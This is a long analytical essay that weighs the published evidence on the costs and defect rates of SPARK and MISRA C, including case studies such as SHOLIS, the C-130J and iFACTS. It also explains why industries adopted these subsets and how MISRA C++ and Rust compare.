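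King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, published the results in 2000. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis. The project took 19 person-years and produced 133,000 lines:

| Kind of line | Number |
|---|---|
| Ada declarations | 13,000 |
| Ada statements | 14,000 |
| Annotations for flow analysis | 54,000 |
| Annotations for proof | 20,000 |
| Blank lines and comments | 32,000 |

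The team wrote more than five lines of annotation for every Ada statement. This ratio overstates the cost of proof, because 44,000 of the annotation lines served only a detailed dependency analysis that proof doesn't need, and the team deliberately spread the flow annotations over many lines.

The table also shows how much a defect rate depends on what counts as a line. The 330 faults the team found during development come to 2.5 per KLOC if every line counts, 12 if only declarations and statements count, and 24 if only statements count. The team fixed these faults, so none of the three figures is a defect rate for the finished product. The paper gives no number for faults in service because the ministry was still evaluating the system.

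### Which checks found the faults

Before writing the code, the team specified the system in Z, a mathematical notation, and wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, largely by hand, which filled 500 pages. They later generated about 9,000 verification conditions from the SPARK code, of which 5,900 concerned run-time errors and 3,100 concerned safety and correct function. The tools proved 6,800 automatically, including 84% of those for run-time errors, which implies about 60% of the rest. Engineers settled the other 2,200 with an interactive prover or, in a few cases, by informal argument.

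*The Value of Verification*, a 1999 version of the paper by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives the share of faults and effort for each phase. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes 330 faults in total and 220 working days a year.

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults found per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 0.51 |
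| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Proof of the SPARK code | 5.5% | 4% | 0.11 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 0.18 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The remaining faults came to light during other work, mostly design and coding.

Proofs of the specification were about ten times as efficient as unit testing. This is the paper's most striking result, but it has little to do with SPARK, because the team could have done the same proofs and then written the program in C.

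The result is fairly convincing because the project included a nearly controlled comparison. Two teams had already reviewed the specification before the proofs began. While the provers worked, independent testers used the same specification to write about 300 pages of test cases. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the testers found four. King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the specification more deeply. Many of the faults were missing cases or contradictions, where two parts of the specification required different behaviour in the same situation.

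Code proof appears to have been about twice as efficient as unit testing, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed many faults. A check of a few of the faults found by unit testing confirmed that proof would have found them too. However, testing found faults in two critical calculations with fractions that proof would have missed, because SPARK's model of arithmetic couldn't handle rounding precisely.

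The two methods also tended to find different kinds of fault. Unit and integration testing found several that could have occurred in realistic use, while code proof mostly found run-time errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK* (2017), a set of slides, gives an example of an error that survived a lot of testing. The code multiplies a number by 10 and then checks that the result is within the permitted range. If the number is large enough, the multiplication overflows before the check runs.

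Code proof did find one significant bug in SHOLIS. The engineers couldn't prove that the main loop preserved a safety property, and found a path through the program that violated it. A developer then went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a clearly invalid state.

The order of the less productive phases is not reliable. A mailing list post by Mentre (2016), *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, ranks integration testing ahead of code proof and acceptance testing ahead of unit testing. The 1999 percentages put both pairs in the opposite order. The 2000 paper used a stricter definition of a fault, which may explain the change. Integration testing found only about three faults and acceptance testing about two, so reclassifying one or two of them could reverse the order.

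King and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They hadn't analysed how serious the faults were, they consider 330 faults too few to be conclusive, and they point out that SHOLIS was a commercial project, not an experiment. Specification proof was also the first check on the project, so it had the most faults left to find.

### Where the proof ran out

SPARK's developers now rate the most critical code in SHOLIS as Platinum, the level for full functional correctness, but that rating fits only the middle of the program.

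A scheduler at the top of the program called everything else. One procedure in the middle had a 315-line postcondition, and a complete postcondition for the scheduler would have been at least ten times as long, so the team decided to prove only selected properties of the scheduler, such as the safety properties.

The device drivers at the lowest level had no formal specification. The engineers gave them contracts stating that the output was some function `f` of the input, without defining `f`. These contracts let the engineers prove the code above the drivers and recorded exactly what those proofs assumed. But a driver that always returned zero would also satisfy such a contract.

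The compiler caused problems that no proof of the source code could have revealed. The team found a bug in its optimiser and switched the optimiser off. To make the program fast enough without it, they turned off Ada's run-time checks, which was safe because they had proved that those checks could never fail. They also found that the compiler was allocating memory dynamically for a large temporary variable, although SPARK then had no dynamic allocation. One engineer wrote a script to search the machine code for calls that allocated memory this way.

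### The same proofs in 2013

Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, quotes a later result from two SPARK developers. Re-proving all of SHOLIS took about 11 minutes on a quad-core computer from 2013, compared with weeks in the original project. The tools left 440 conditions unproved instead of 2,200.

This is good and unusually clean evidence that the tools improved, because the program stayed the same. Grazebrook, who worked at Airbus, objects that it leaves out how much software a person can produce with a given effort, and whether that software is any better. The 2013 run reused contracts and annotations that engineers had spent months writing. The 440 remaining conditions are also probably harder than average.

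### The C-130J and a fifth of the normal cost

The most famous claim about SPARK's cost concerns Lockheed's C-130J military transport aircraft. About 80% of its mission computer's core software was in SPARK. According to Lockheed, certification testing went ahead "for less than a fifth of the normal cost in industry".

Amey's *Correctness By Construction* (2002) repeats this sentence without saying where Lockheed published it. So does a brochure by Altran Praxis, then called Praxis Critical Systems. The brochure reprints a technical paper from the project, but the figure isn't in that paper. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* gives a more precise version from 2000, in which Lockheed saved 80% of the budget it had expected to spend on MC/DC testing.

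Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, required it for level A software. MC/DC testing is expensive, but it is only one part of certification. Lockheed's own forecast is also a different baseline from the normal industry cost, and a company can beat its forecast just because the forecast was too high.

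Chapman adds that SPARK "cannot take all the credit". Lockheed had a mature development process and wrote its requirements as precise tables, from which it could generate test cases directly. Before the MC/DC tests, Lockheed used only SPARK's flow analysis, so the saving didn't come from proof, which came later, in Britain.

There is still a good reason to believe that flow analysis saved some money. Amey describes a function that decides whether an alarm bell should ring in the cockpit. In condensed form, with different names, it looks like this:

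```ada
function Bell_On (Level : Alert) return Boolean is
   Ring : Boolean;
begin
   if Level = Warning then
      Ring := True;
   elsif Level = Advisory then
      Ring := False;
   end if;
   return Ring;
end Bell_On;
```

The bell should also ring for a third kind of alert, a caution, but the programmer forgot that case. `Ring` then contains whatever was left in memory. Most leftover values are nonzero, and the compiler treats those as true, so the bell usually rings. A tester could run this path many times without seeing a failure. Flow analysis reports straight away that `Ring` may have no value.

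Amey says that a week of normal testing had failed to diagnose this error and that SPARK's tools identified it in 20 minutes. Chapman describes a very similar error and gives 30 person-days for testing and one hour for analysis. Analysis was far quicker in both accounts, which may describe two incidents or be versions of one story that changed as people retold it.

Lockheed made broader claims at a conference workshop in 2000: code quality ten times the industry norm for level A, productivity four times that of its earlier comparable programs, and development cost half that of typical software that isn't safety-critical. The productivity and cost figures are hard to reconcile with Amey's remark that people often put the cost of level A software at five times that of non-critical software. If SPARK quadrupled productivity and cut cost to half that of non-critical software, Lockheed's earlier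 programs must have cost only about twice as much as non-critical software. Lockheed may already have been unusually efficient, or the figures may have different baselines.

The brochure then multiplies the fourfold gain by another fourfold gain on a smaller aircraft, the C-27J, to get 16. But the C-27J project reused some of the earlier code, and savings from reuse are weak evidence about the language.

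### Four anomalies per thousand lines

The British defence ministry later paid for an independent analysis of the C-130J's software. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) gives anomaly rates from this kind of work on military avionics. German worked for QinetiQ, a defence technology company.

| Language | Average anomalies per KLOC | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
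| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| SPARK | 4 | not given | not given |

German's averages don't support Amey's summary of the C-130J analysis, which is that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of Ada code, and Ada code a tenth of the errors of C code. In German's averages, SPARK's error rate is about a sixth of Ada's, and Ada's ranges from about a seventh of C's to almost the same as C's. Automatically generated Ada code had an error rate nearly as low as SPARK's.

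"Anomaly" is also a much broader term than "bug". *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls about seven categories of anomaly, ranging from defects that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents. German estimates that about 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications, but doesn't give the percentage for each language.

The most useful source on these figures is Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J. He examined the C program with 500 anomalies per KLOC himself, and reports in *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019) that its design didn't match its requirements and its code didn't match its design. A team that works like that would probably write poor software in any language. By contrast, the mission computer had exceptionally good requirements, and Daniels remembers four anomalies per KLOC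 as its rate, so German's "average" for SPARK may come from that program alone.

Daniels also undermines a popular argument against MC/DC testing, which only level A requires. German and Amey both report that level A code was no better than level B code, and they question whether such testing is worthwhile. Amey says the code had already been cleared to level A standards. But according to Daniels, most of the software had not yet been through full verification, because the analysts were under time pressure and had to start their analysis before testing. If so, the comparison can't show whether the tests were effective.

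Two figures in German's article get less attention: independent reviewers who only read the code found about 60% of all the anomalies, and full formal verification, done after the code was written, covered around five lines per person-day. At that speed, verifying the 500,000 safety-critical lines in a typical military aircraft would take 100,000 person-days. German puts the cost of analysing such an aircraft at less than $13 million, which would be under $130 per person-day, so most of the code must have received a much lighter analysis.

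### MULTOS CA and Tokeneer

The figure of 0.04 faults per KLOC comes from the MULTOS CA, a system that issues digital certificates for smart cards. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman of Praxis, which built the system, published it in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 2002, based on four faults in about 100,000 lines during the first year of use. For comparison, slides by the safety consultancy Adelard quote a view that about one fault per KLOC is world class and that rates below 0.1 are exceptional.

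This figure counts actual faults in a delivered product, which makes it more useful than the SHOLIS or C-130J figures. But only about 30% of the code was in SPARK, as Chapman's earlier paper shows. Another 30% was in full Ada, 30% in C++, and the rest in C and SQL. The low rate therefore reflects Praxis' whole way of working. It also counts only the faults that showed up in one year of one system's use, and more users or more varied inputs might have revealed others.

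Tokeneer was a demonstration project that Praxis carried out for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The system uses fingerprints or similar data to control who can enter a secure room. *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK* gives its size as about 10,000 lines, with 2,623 verification conditions. The tools proved 95.8% of them automatically, engineers proved 43 with an interactive prover, and reviewers accepted the remaining 67, about one condition in 39, without a machine proof. The corresponding figure for the iFACTS air traffic control tools is one in 765.

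Thomas (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, says that Tokeneer's productivity was the highest the NSA had seen on any project and that the quality was "exemplary". Martyn Thomas founded Praxis, and his post gives no numbers for the NSA's other projects. He acknowledges that Tokeneer had an exceptional team. A small demonstration with a hand-picked team shows what is possible, but a manager can't use it to predict the cost of a large project with ordinary staff.

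### What proof costs today

Better provers have removed much of the routine work since then. In 2010, Chapman wrote a SPARK version of Skein, an algorithm that computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Proving that it had no run-time errors involved 367 verification conditions. According to AdaCore's *SPARKSkein*, 23 of them needed the interactive prover and "a substantial effort", even though Chapman is a leading expert. The work also uncovered an obscure bug in the original C version.

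The cost now depends mainly on what a team wants to prove. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* compares the amount of extra code in several proofs of full correctness:

| Program | Contracts, relative to ordinary code | Ghost code, relative to ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting algorithm | not given | about the same |
| Red-black trees without dynamic memory | 2 times | 5 times |
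| Arithmetic on very large integers | 0.1 times | 5 times |

The integer library needed very little specification, because it is easy to state what multiplication should do. It needed a lot of ghost code because it is hard to prove that an efficient multiplication algorithm does it. Programs like this are among the hardest to prove. For proving only the absence of run-time errors, SPARK's developers describe the extra investment as "relatively small" but give no figure.

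Engineers have to repair any proof that a change breaks, but computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, a mailing list post about iFACTS, says a complete proof took three hours and checking a small change took about 15 minutes. The developers therefore ran the proof before submitting any change.

Engineers' time is harder to measure. When asked how long it had taken to deal with the conditions that the tools couldn't prove automatically on that system, Chapman gave the number of conditions and said that the effort was hard to break down. Counts of verification conditions and ghost code are easy to collect because the tools produce them, but they don't include the time an engineer spends on a failed proof.

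### Do MISRA violations predict faults?

Unlike SPARK, MISRA C has no famous success stories with defect rates, but a few researchers have tested whether the lines that break its rules are the ones that contain the faults.

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen studied this in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008) and in a 2009 follow-up on a larger industrial program. Both studies used the 2004 edition of MISRA C. The researchers combined a MISRA checker's output with each project's history of changes and bug reports, and counted a line as faulty if engineers had changed it to fix a reported bug. For each rule, they tested whether violations fell on faulty lines more often than randomly chosen lines would. They also checked whether violations and faults rose and fell together from one version to the next.

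In the second study, ten rules were significant predictors of where the faults were. The 2004 edition has 142 guidelines, so there was no such evidence for the great majority. This casts doubt on any rule of thumb that converts a total number of violations into a number of bugs, such as the one from the Toyota trial. The total combines violations of a few informative rules with violations of many uninformative ones, which may make up most of it.

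But the method can't show that the other rules are useless. If every programmer on a project obeys the ban on recursion, the code contains no recursion to study, however many faults the ban has prevented. The method also has trouble with missing code, because a forgotten check isn't on any line. And some rules exist to make code easier to review, so their benefit wouldn't show up on the lines that break them.

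In *Language Subsetting in an Industrial Context* (2007), Les Hatton, a long-standing critic of MISRA C, applied the 1998 and 2004 editions to the same collection of software to see whether the newer rules were better at identifying real problems. He concluded that the false positive rate was still unacceptably high and that complying with the rules might make software worse.

Hatton's false positives include code that breaks a rule but has nothing wrong with it. MISRA's defenders could fairly reply that a language subset excludes some safe code along with the dangerous code. This reply is weaker for existing software, where somebody has to change the safe code.

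### How a harmless fix can add a fault

Boogerd and Moonen give the same warning as Hatton, because every change to a program has some chance of introducing a new fault. Suppose that a share *r* of the violations are real faults, and that each fix has a probability *p* of creating one. Fixing *N* violations then removes about *rN* faults and adds about *pN*, so the program ends up with more faults if *p* is greater than *r*. For example, if there are 1,000 violations, one in 200 is a real fault, and one in 100 fixes creates a new fault, then fixing them all removes about five faults and adds about ten.

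Rule 11.11 in the 2025 edition, which asks for explicit comparisons with `NULL`, shows how such a slip can happen:

```c
if (!p)        { return ERROR; }   /* Offending, but correct */
if (p != NULL) { return ERROR; }   /* Compliant, but the test is reversed */
if (p == NULL) { return ERROR; }   /* Compliant and correct */
```

An engineer who has to change several hundred of these lines may well write `!=` once where `==` belongs, and the MISRA checker will accept it. Tests would probably catch this mistake, but they are less likely to catch a bad cast, such as the ones engineers added by trial and error on the automotive project that exida described.

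The calculation supports following the rules from the beginning, because a programmer who writes `p == NULL` in new code isn't changing working code, so *p* hardly matters. It also supports fixing violations of only a few informative rules in old code and leaving the rest alone. MISRA's procedures for deviations and older code allow this. The danger is well argued, but its size is unknown because neither researcher measured *p* for MISRA fixes specifically.

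### The biases these figures share

Praxis, which sold SPARK, also built SHOLIS, the MULTOS CA and Tokeneer, and sent a team to help with the C-130J. Chapman worked on several of these projects and wrote or co-wrote many of the reports. He is often more careful than the people who quote him, but the record depends heavily on one company's account of its own work.

The teams were unusual too. All four engineers who did the proofs for SHOLIS were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for years. Engineers like these might have produced good software in any language. Nobody built the same system again without SPARK, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effects of the team, the specification and the customer's demands.

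Failures are rarely written up, but Chapman describes one, a SIL 4 control system. The team generated Ada code from diagrams and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, the late changes distorted the design, and the finished system didn't meet its requirements. Chapman concludes that converting code to SPARK afterwards is a bad idea, but gives no costs, so the losses can't be compared with the savings claimed elsewhere.

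Some of the claims don't depend much on these biases. SHOLIS shows that a commercial team could prove 27,000 lines of Ada free of run-time errors in the 1990s, and anyone can confirm that the tools are much faster now. The alarm-bell function shows why flow analysis finds certain errors more cheaply than testing does. The MULTOS CA had very few reported faults in its first year. The figures of a fifth of the cost, ten times the quality and 16 times the productivity have much weaker support and shouldn't be used in a budget.

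The evidence supports enforcing some MISRA C rules more strongly than others, but it doesn't establish how many faults the full set prevents or what compliance costs. A fair test would have several ordinary teams build the same system with and without the restrictions, then compare the number of faults in service. Doing this with human engineers would be so expensive that companies have understandably relied on case studies instead.

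## Which industries adopted the subsets, and why

Companies had to choose their languages without a trial of that kind, and most makers of embedded systems chose C. MISRA C is now routine in the car industry. SPARK has far fewer users, including a fighter aircraft programme, an air traffic control centre and, since 2019, the chip maker NVIDIA. This difference is explained less by technical merits than by the fact that a company could adopt MISRA C and keep its compilers, existing code and programmers.

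### MISRA C in cars

According to MISRA, its C guidelines developed as the use of C in vehicles grew, so carmakers had the rules while they were still forming their programming habits. Surveys suggest the guidelines are now common in the industry, though far from universal.

The latest figures come from Perforce, which sells a MISRA checker and whose respondents may not be typical of the industry. In its *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), 82% of respondents used at least one coding standard, down four percentage points from the year before. The trade magazine Design Solutions reports from the same survey that 61% used MISRA, up eight points and back to its 2024 level. That figure seems to combine the C and C++ guidelines. Oddly, respondents whose main concern was safety were the least likely to use a coding standard, at 79%.

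*BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020) cites a survey of 1,703 firmware designers across industries. Apart from companies' private standards, MISRA C was the most widely used coding standard, followed by one from Barr's firm. Together they were the main basis for the coding standards of more than 40% of respondents. Bagnara, Barr and Hill have a commercial interest in both standards, and they concede that the survey offers no statistical guarantees.

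Embedded Computing Design's *Safety-critical software development surprisingly short on standards, analysis, and review* reports on a survey of over 1,700 people, about 28% of whom were designing devices that could kill or injure someone. Of that group, 17% did not use a coding standard.

MISRA C is much less common in C programming generally. In JetBrains' *The State of C 2025*, 10% of almost 900 C developers followed it, and 44% followed no guidelines. However, 43% of the respondents were students, some of them with jobs.

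### SPARK in a fighter aircraft

SPARK's first large user was the Eurofighter Typhoon programme, which chose it in the early 1990s for all its Risk Class 1 systems, the most critical ones. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, the programme at first adopted only the language subset and the flow analysis, because the provers and computers of the time were too weak for more.

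SPARK's first big customer did little proof. Its developers used a restricted language and a static analyser, much as a MISRA C team does, but SPARK's flow analysis was sound for the errors it covered. Lockheed took a similar approach on the C-130J, where proof came after flow analysis.

### iFACTS and its conflicting figures

The iFACTS tools predict the paths of aircraft over England and Wales and warn controllers of possible conflicts. They replaced paper strips at a control centre that handles about 5,500 flights a day. Chapman, in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, dates the start of implementation to October 2006 and full operation to December 2011. The slides break down the SPARK and Ada code as follows:

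| Kind of line | Number |
|---|---|
| Code | 529,000 |
| SPARK contracts | 74,000 |
| Comments | 171,000 |
| Blank lines | 116,000 |
| Total | 890,000 |

The 529,000 lines of code contain about 250,000 declarations and statements, and people usually quote the smaller figure. SHOLIS, the ship's helicopter system, also had 74,000 lines of annotation, but for only 27,000 declarations and statements, partly because its team set out to prove more than the absence of run-time errors.

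A few iFACTS modules, such as those that call the operating system, are written in full Ada because SPARK was impractical for them. A thin layer beneath the graphical interface is written in MISRA C.

Published counts of the verification conditions differ. Chapman gives 152,927, including the 200 that people settled by review, while *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* gives "over 120,000" from more than 200,000 lines of code.

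These figures are compatible, since 152,927 is over 120,000, but the lower one probably comes from an earlier version of the program. Engineers have maintained and upgraded iFACTS since January 2012, and Chapman (2015) says they reproduce the proof daily, so the count changes with the program. Both pairs of figures give about 0.6 conditions per line, which fits this explanation.

Chapman's slides from 2016 conflict with the 2015 breakdown over the 200 reviewed conditions. In the slides, he says that lemmas handled everything the tools couldn't prove alone, "so 100% automation". The team may have found lemmas for the last 200 by then. But the slides repeat the old percentage for automatic proof, so Chapman may have left out a detail. The 2015 breakdown is safer to use.

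### NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA had written its critical embedded software in C and C++ for years, and its managers disliked never knowing when they had tested enough. They worried mainly about security, because attackers were targeting firmware, which is expensive to update once a product has shipped.

AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a vendor's case study, describes a trial in the last quarter of 2018 in which a small team converted nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. One program was a root of trust, the code that other security processors rely on, and the other resized protected regions for a real-time operating system. AdaCore's *NVIDIA is joining the Ada and SPARK adopter wave* (2019) announced that NVIDIA had selected SPARK and Ada for security-critical firmware in its graphics processors.

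NVIDIA had five trained SPARK developers at the end of 2018 and over fifty by the second quarter of 2022. But the company had more than 25,000 employees, and its teams mostly used SPARK for small pieces of code. James Xu, a manager there, had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C. He found the delay "a minor annoyance", provided that teams applied SPARK to small, well-isolated components. Cameron Buschardt, an engineer, said that his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms were "disastrous", though he later became an advocate. These accounts come from a seller's case study, and such studies rarely include customers who gave up.

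SPARK has since entered the car industry through NVIDIA. Cox (2025), in *AdaCore and NVIDIA Bring Ada, SPARK Languages to Autonomous Vehicle Development*, reports that the two companies would publish a process for using the languages under the car standard ISO 26262. According to Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025), NVIDIA chose Ada and SPARK for part of DRIVE OS, its operating system for autonomous vehicles, which includes components at the standard's highest integrity levels. NVIDIA's choice makes it easier for a carmaker to adopt the languages too, but one supplier's decision is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

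### Railways and proofs about models

Railway engineers have often applied proof to a model of the system instead of the source code. One reason is probably that an interlocking has to prevent signallers from setting routes that would bring two trains together, and a proof that its code never overflows would not show that it does.

The conference report *COMPASS ’95 Tenth Annual Conference on Computer Assurance* describes an early example from the Netherlands. S.F.M. van Vlijmen and J.W.C. Koorn modelled the interlocking at Hoorn-Kersenboogerd station in muCRL, a formal language for describing interacting processes, and verified the model with automated tools.

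The engineers of Paris Métro Line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, used the B method. They wrote an abstract specification, refined it in steps until it was close to a program, and proved that each step preserved what the specification required. A translator then turned the result into Ada. SPARK would have added little, since the engineers had already done the proof in B.

The older railway standard highly recommended Ada, but that doesn't show how many suppliers used it. Evidence on MISRA C is similarly indirect. CodeSecure's *Best Practices for Embedded Source Code Analysis* lists railways among the sectors whose leading developers accept the guidelines, but CodeSecure sells a MISRA checker, and developers may accept guidelines without using them. Adoption is therefore less certain in rail than in the other two industries.

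### The US Ada mandate

SPARK is a subset of Ada, so its market depends on Ada's. The main sponsor of Ada was the US Department of Defense, whose systems used an estimated 450 or more languages and dialects in the 1970s. The department wanted to replace them with a single language. It required Ada for new mission-critical software from 1983 and for most other software from 1987, and projects needed a waiver to use anything else.

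Many managers at the US Department of Defense used languages other than Ada without requesting a waiver. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that the department had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, though far more projects were using other languages. In 1994, C made up 22% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages, against 33% for Ada, even though C had never been on the approved list. Other managers feared that a waiver request would reflect badly on them, and some used Ada where it made no economic sense.

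The Council advised the department to either keep the requirement for warfighting software and spend about $15 million a year supporting Ada, or drop it entirely. Paige (1997) dropped the requirement in a memo of 29 April, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the office in charge of Ada would close that September.

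Ada vendors disagreed about how much the end of the Ada mandate mattered. In a 1997 article by Keller, Ralph Crafts of OC Systems called it a "zero proposal" because nobody had enforced the mandate, but he still thought it was a mistake to have no strong language policy. Jerry Rudisin of Rational hoped that engineers would resent Ada less once they were free to refuse it.

The end of the mandate may have weakened the companies that made Ada tools, but it can't explain why carmakers chose C. The mandate had never applied to them, and Ford and Land Rover were writing rules for C before it ended. Ada had also failed to spread while the mandate was in force. One estimate that the Council cites put its share at 2% of all US applications.

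### Compilers and existing code

According to the Council, good Ada compilers took several years to appear after the language's debut in 1980, and the first ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and sold in greater numbers, so a new processor usually got a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last. Bagnara and colleagues note that C compilers exist for almost any processor, including the tiny ones in hearing aids. A supplier that chooses its chips by price can therefore nearly always use C, and can follow MISRA C with whatever compiler comes with the chip.

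A language's tools, libraries and experienced users attract more users. A National Research Council committee thought this was probably the main reason many commercial firms chose C or C++, even where their own technical evaluations had favoured Ada. Two of the committee's members came from firms that sold Ada products, so they had some reason to take this view, but the argument also fits what happened afterwards.

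MISRA C is also easier to adopt for companies with existing C code. They can apply it to new files, treat old ones more leniently and record the difference, whereas moving to SPARK means rewriting each component. Because SPARK code can link with C, a company can rewrite only some components, as NVIDIA did, but NVIDIA's engineers still had to choose which ones were worth the effort.

### The supply of programmers

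*Ada and Beyond* estimated that about 90,000 of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States knew Ada in the mid-1990s. Only six of the 53 top-ranked computer science programmes offered a course in it. Ada accounted for less than 3% of more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in newspaper job advertisements, while C and C++ each accounted for over 23%. An engineer could reasonably worry that learning Ada would hurt their career.

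Large projects have dealt with the shortage by training people. The iFACTS implementation team had up to 130 people across four sites. Altran taught 57 engineers to read Z, the notation used in the specification, in three-day courses, and they were reasonably fluent after a week on the job. The 11 people who learned to write Z needed about three months. NVIDIA set up its own SPARK training and reported that developers learned quickly.

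A shortage of programmers therefore makes a first project slower and more expensive, but a determined company can overcome it. But iFACTS and NVIDIA both had plenty of money, and a small supplier with one urgent contract may not be able to wait three months.

### Certification, tool prices and liability

Certification gives a C team little reason to switch to SPARK. Under IEC 61508, C with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis already gets the best available grade, and the railway standard makes formal proof optional. NVIDIA's safety assessor considered SPARK preferable to C and C++ for safety-critical applications, as long as the developers had enough training. That opinion may help persuade other assessors, but it doesn't reduce what a C team has to do. When the British Ministry of Defence insisted on proof for SHOLIS, the supplier used SPARK.

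Tool prices mattered more in the 1980s than they do now. A free Ada compiler, GNAT, was available by the mid-1990s, and Chapman notes in his 2016 slides that all the SPARK tools are free too. Companies may still pay for support and training, but they also pay for MISRA checkers.

The evidence on liability and procurement is limited. Altran, which took over Praxis, typically gave customers a warranty of three to five years that covered the cost of fixing the software but not the consequences of a failure. Customers had made three claims in more than 20 years, one of them about a cosmetic fault. Under such terms, a supplier with few defects saves some repair work, but others bear most of the cost of an accident or a grounded fleet. That would give suppliers a weak incentive to invest in proof, though one company's terms don't show how the whole market works. The Toyota verdict is also of little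 help as evidence, since it set no standard for code.

Some buyers reward the extra assurance. Buschardt said that NVIDIA's customers review its security closely and that SPARK makes the product "much easier to sell". Such buyers can ask for a proof and check what it covers, which car buyers can't easily do. Car buyers also probably wouldn't pay more for a brake controller with fewer latent faults.

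### The practitioners' account and its critics

White, Matthews and Chapman's *Formal verification* (2017) reviews 20 years of projects at Altran UK. They conclude that formal methods have succeeded in systems of national importance but remain in "an industrial niche". In their view, governments and suppliers are looking for a way to fix poor software while the wider industry resists a "proven solution".

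The subsets have not been proven to reduce costs or defect rates. The National Research Council judged in 1997 that the available data were not enough to determine how much the choice of language affects a project's outcome. Most of the case studies published since then come from SPARK's own developers. A manager who has read them carefully could still decide to stay with C, particularly for a product with a large existing codebase and few buyers who ask for proof.

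Chapman has also blamed demand. In slides published by Frama-C, he asks why almost all well-known analysers are unsound and answers that "the market decided". In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne considers the usual economic explanation, that the methods are too expensive, partly true but not very informative.

SPARK's developers have responded by making it easier to adopt the language in stages. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross et al., 2018) describes experiments at Thales in which teams introduced SPARK gradually into their existing processes. A team can begin with the subset and flow analysis, as the Typhoon programme did, and add proof only where it seems worth the effort.

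## Rust and MISRA C++ as successors

A team that wants a more modern language than C can choose C++ or Rust instead of SPARK. C++ adds classes, exceptions and a large library to C, and the team can restrict it with MISRA C++. Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors unless the programmer opts out of its checks. C++ is the easier move for a company with a lot of C code, but people have to write a rule for each pitfall in the language and build tools to check those rules.

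### MISRA C++ from 2008 to 2026

The first edition of MISRA C++ came out on 5 June 2008 (Ward, *MISRA C++ published*, 2008). It has 228 rules, written for the 2003 version of the language (Perforce, *Achieve Uncompromising Safety and Reliability with MISRA*). C++ then changed a great deal. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, chose C++14 for its Adaptive Platform, so it released its own rules for that version in March 2017. Parasoft estimates that about 70% of the 2008 guidelines went into the AUTOSAR set unchanged.

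The two organisations later merged their rules, and MISRA (2023) published the result as MISRA C++:2023 in October of that year. Its 175 rules and four directives cover C++17, although C++20 had by then been the current standard for almost three years.

Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One* (2026) explains that the 2026 corrigendum adds no guidelines but clears up ambiguities. The 2023 text had used "assignment" in a sense that clashed with the C++ standard, so MISRA introduced the term "converting transfer" and changed over a dozen rules to match. MISRA also loosened a rule that had accidentally banned a safe and widely used pattern. With these changes, checking tools may give different results on unchanged code.

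Rule 9.5.2 shows what modern C++ adds to the problem. It allows at most one function call in the header of a loop over a collection:

```cpp
/* Offending */
for (int r : receive_message().readings()) { send(r); }

/* Compliant */
auto message = receive_message();
for (int r : message.readings()) { send(r); }
```

Suppose `readings` returns a reference to a list inside the message. Josuttis shows in *Fix the range-based for loop* that the compiler treats such a loop as several statements, the first of which stores the reference in a hidden variable. In C++17, the unnamed message is destroyed at the end of that first statement. The loop then reads a list that no longer exists, which is undefined behaviour, and a reviewer can't see the statement that causes it.

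A tool can enforce the rule just by counting function calls, but the rule also forbids some safe loops, such as one where `readings` returns a copy of the list.

C++23 removes this trap by keeping such temporary objects alive until the loop ends. But *Annex C (informative) Compatibility*, part of the draft standard, includes a program that the change breaks. The program takes a lock in the loop's header and takes the same lock again in the body. In C++20 the first lock was released before the body ran, but in C++23 it is still held, so the program deadlocks.

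MISRA C++ also has rules for exceptions. A programmer can mark a function `noexcept` to promise that no exception will leave it. If one does, the program terminates, so under Rule 18.5.1 programmers should not let that happen. To check this, a tool has to know which exceptions can leave each function that the marked one calls.

### What the Rust compiler guarantees

Rust gets most of its memory safety from ownership, the idea that SPARK later adapted for its pointers. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces the ownership rules. It also makes sure that no reference, Rust's ordinary kind of pointer, outlives the data it refers to. Written out in Rust, the hidden step of the C++ loop looks like this:

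```rust
let readings = receive_message().readings();   // rejected
for r in readings {
    send(*r);
}
```

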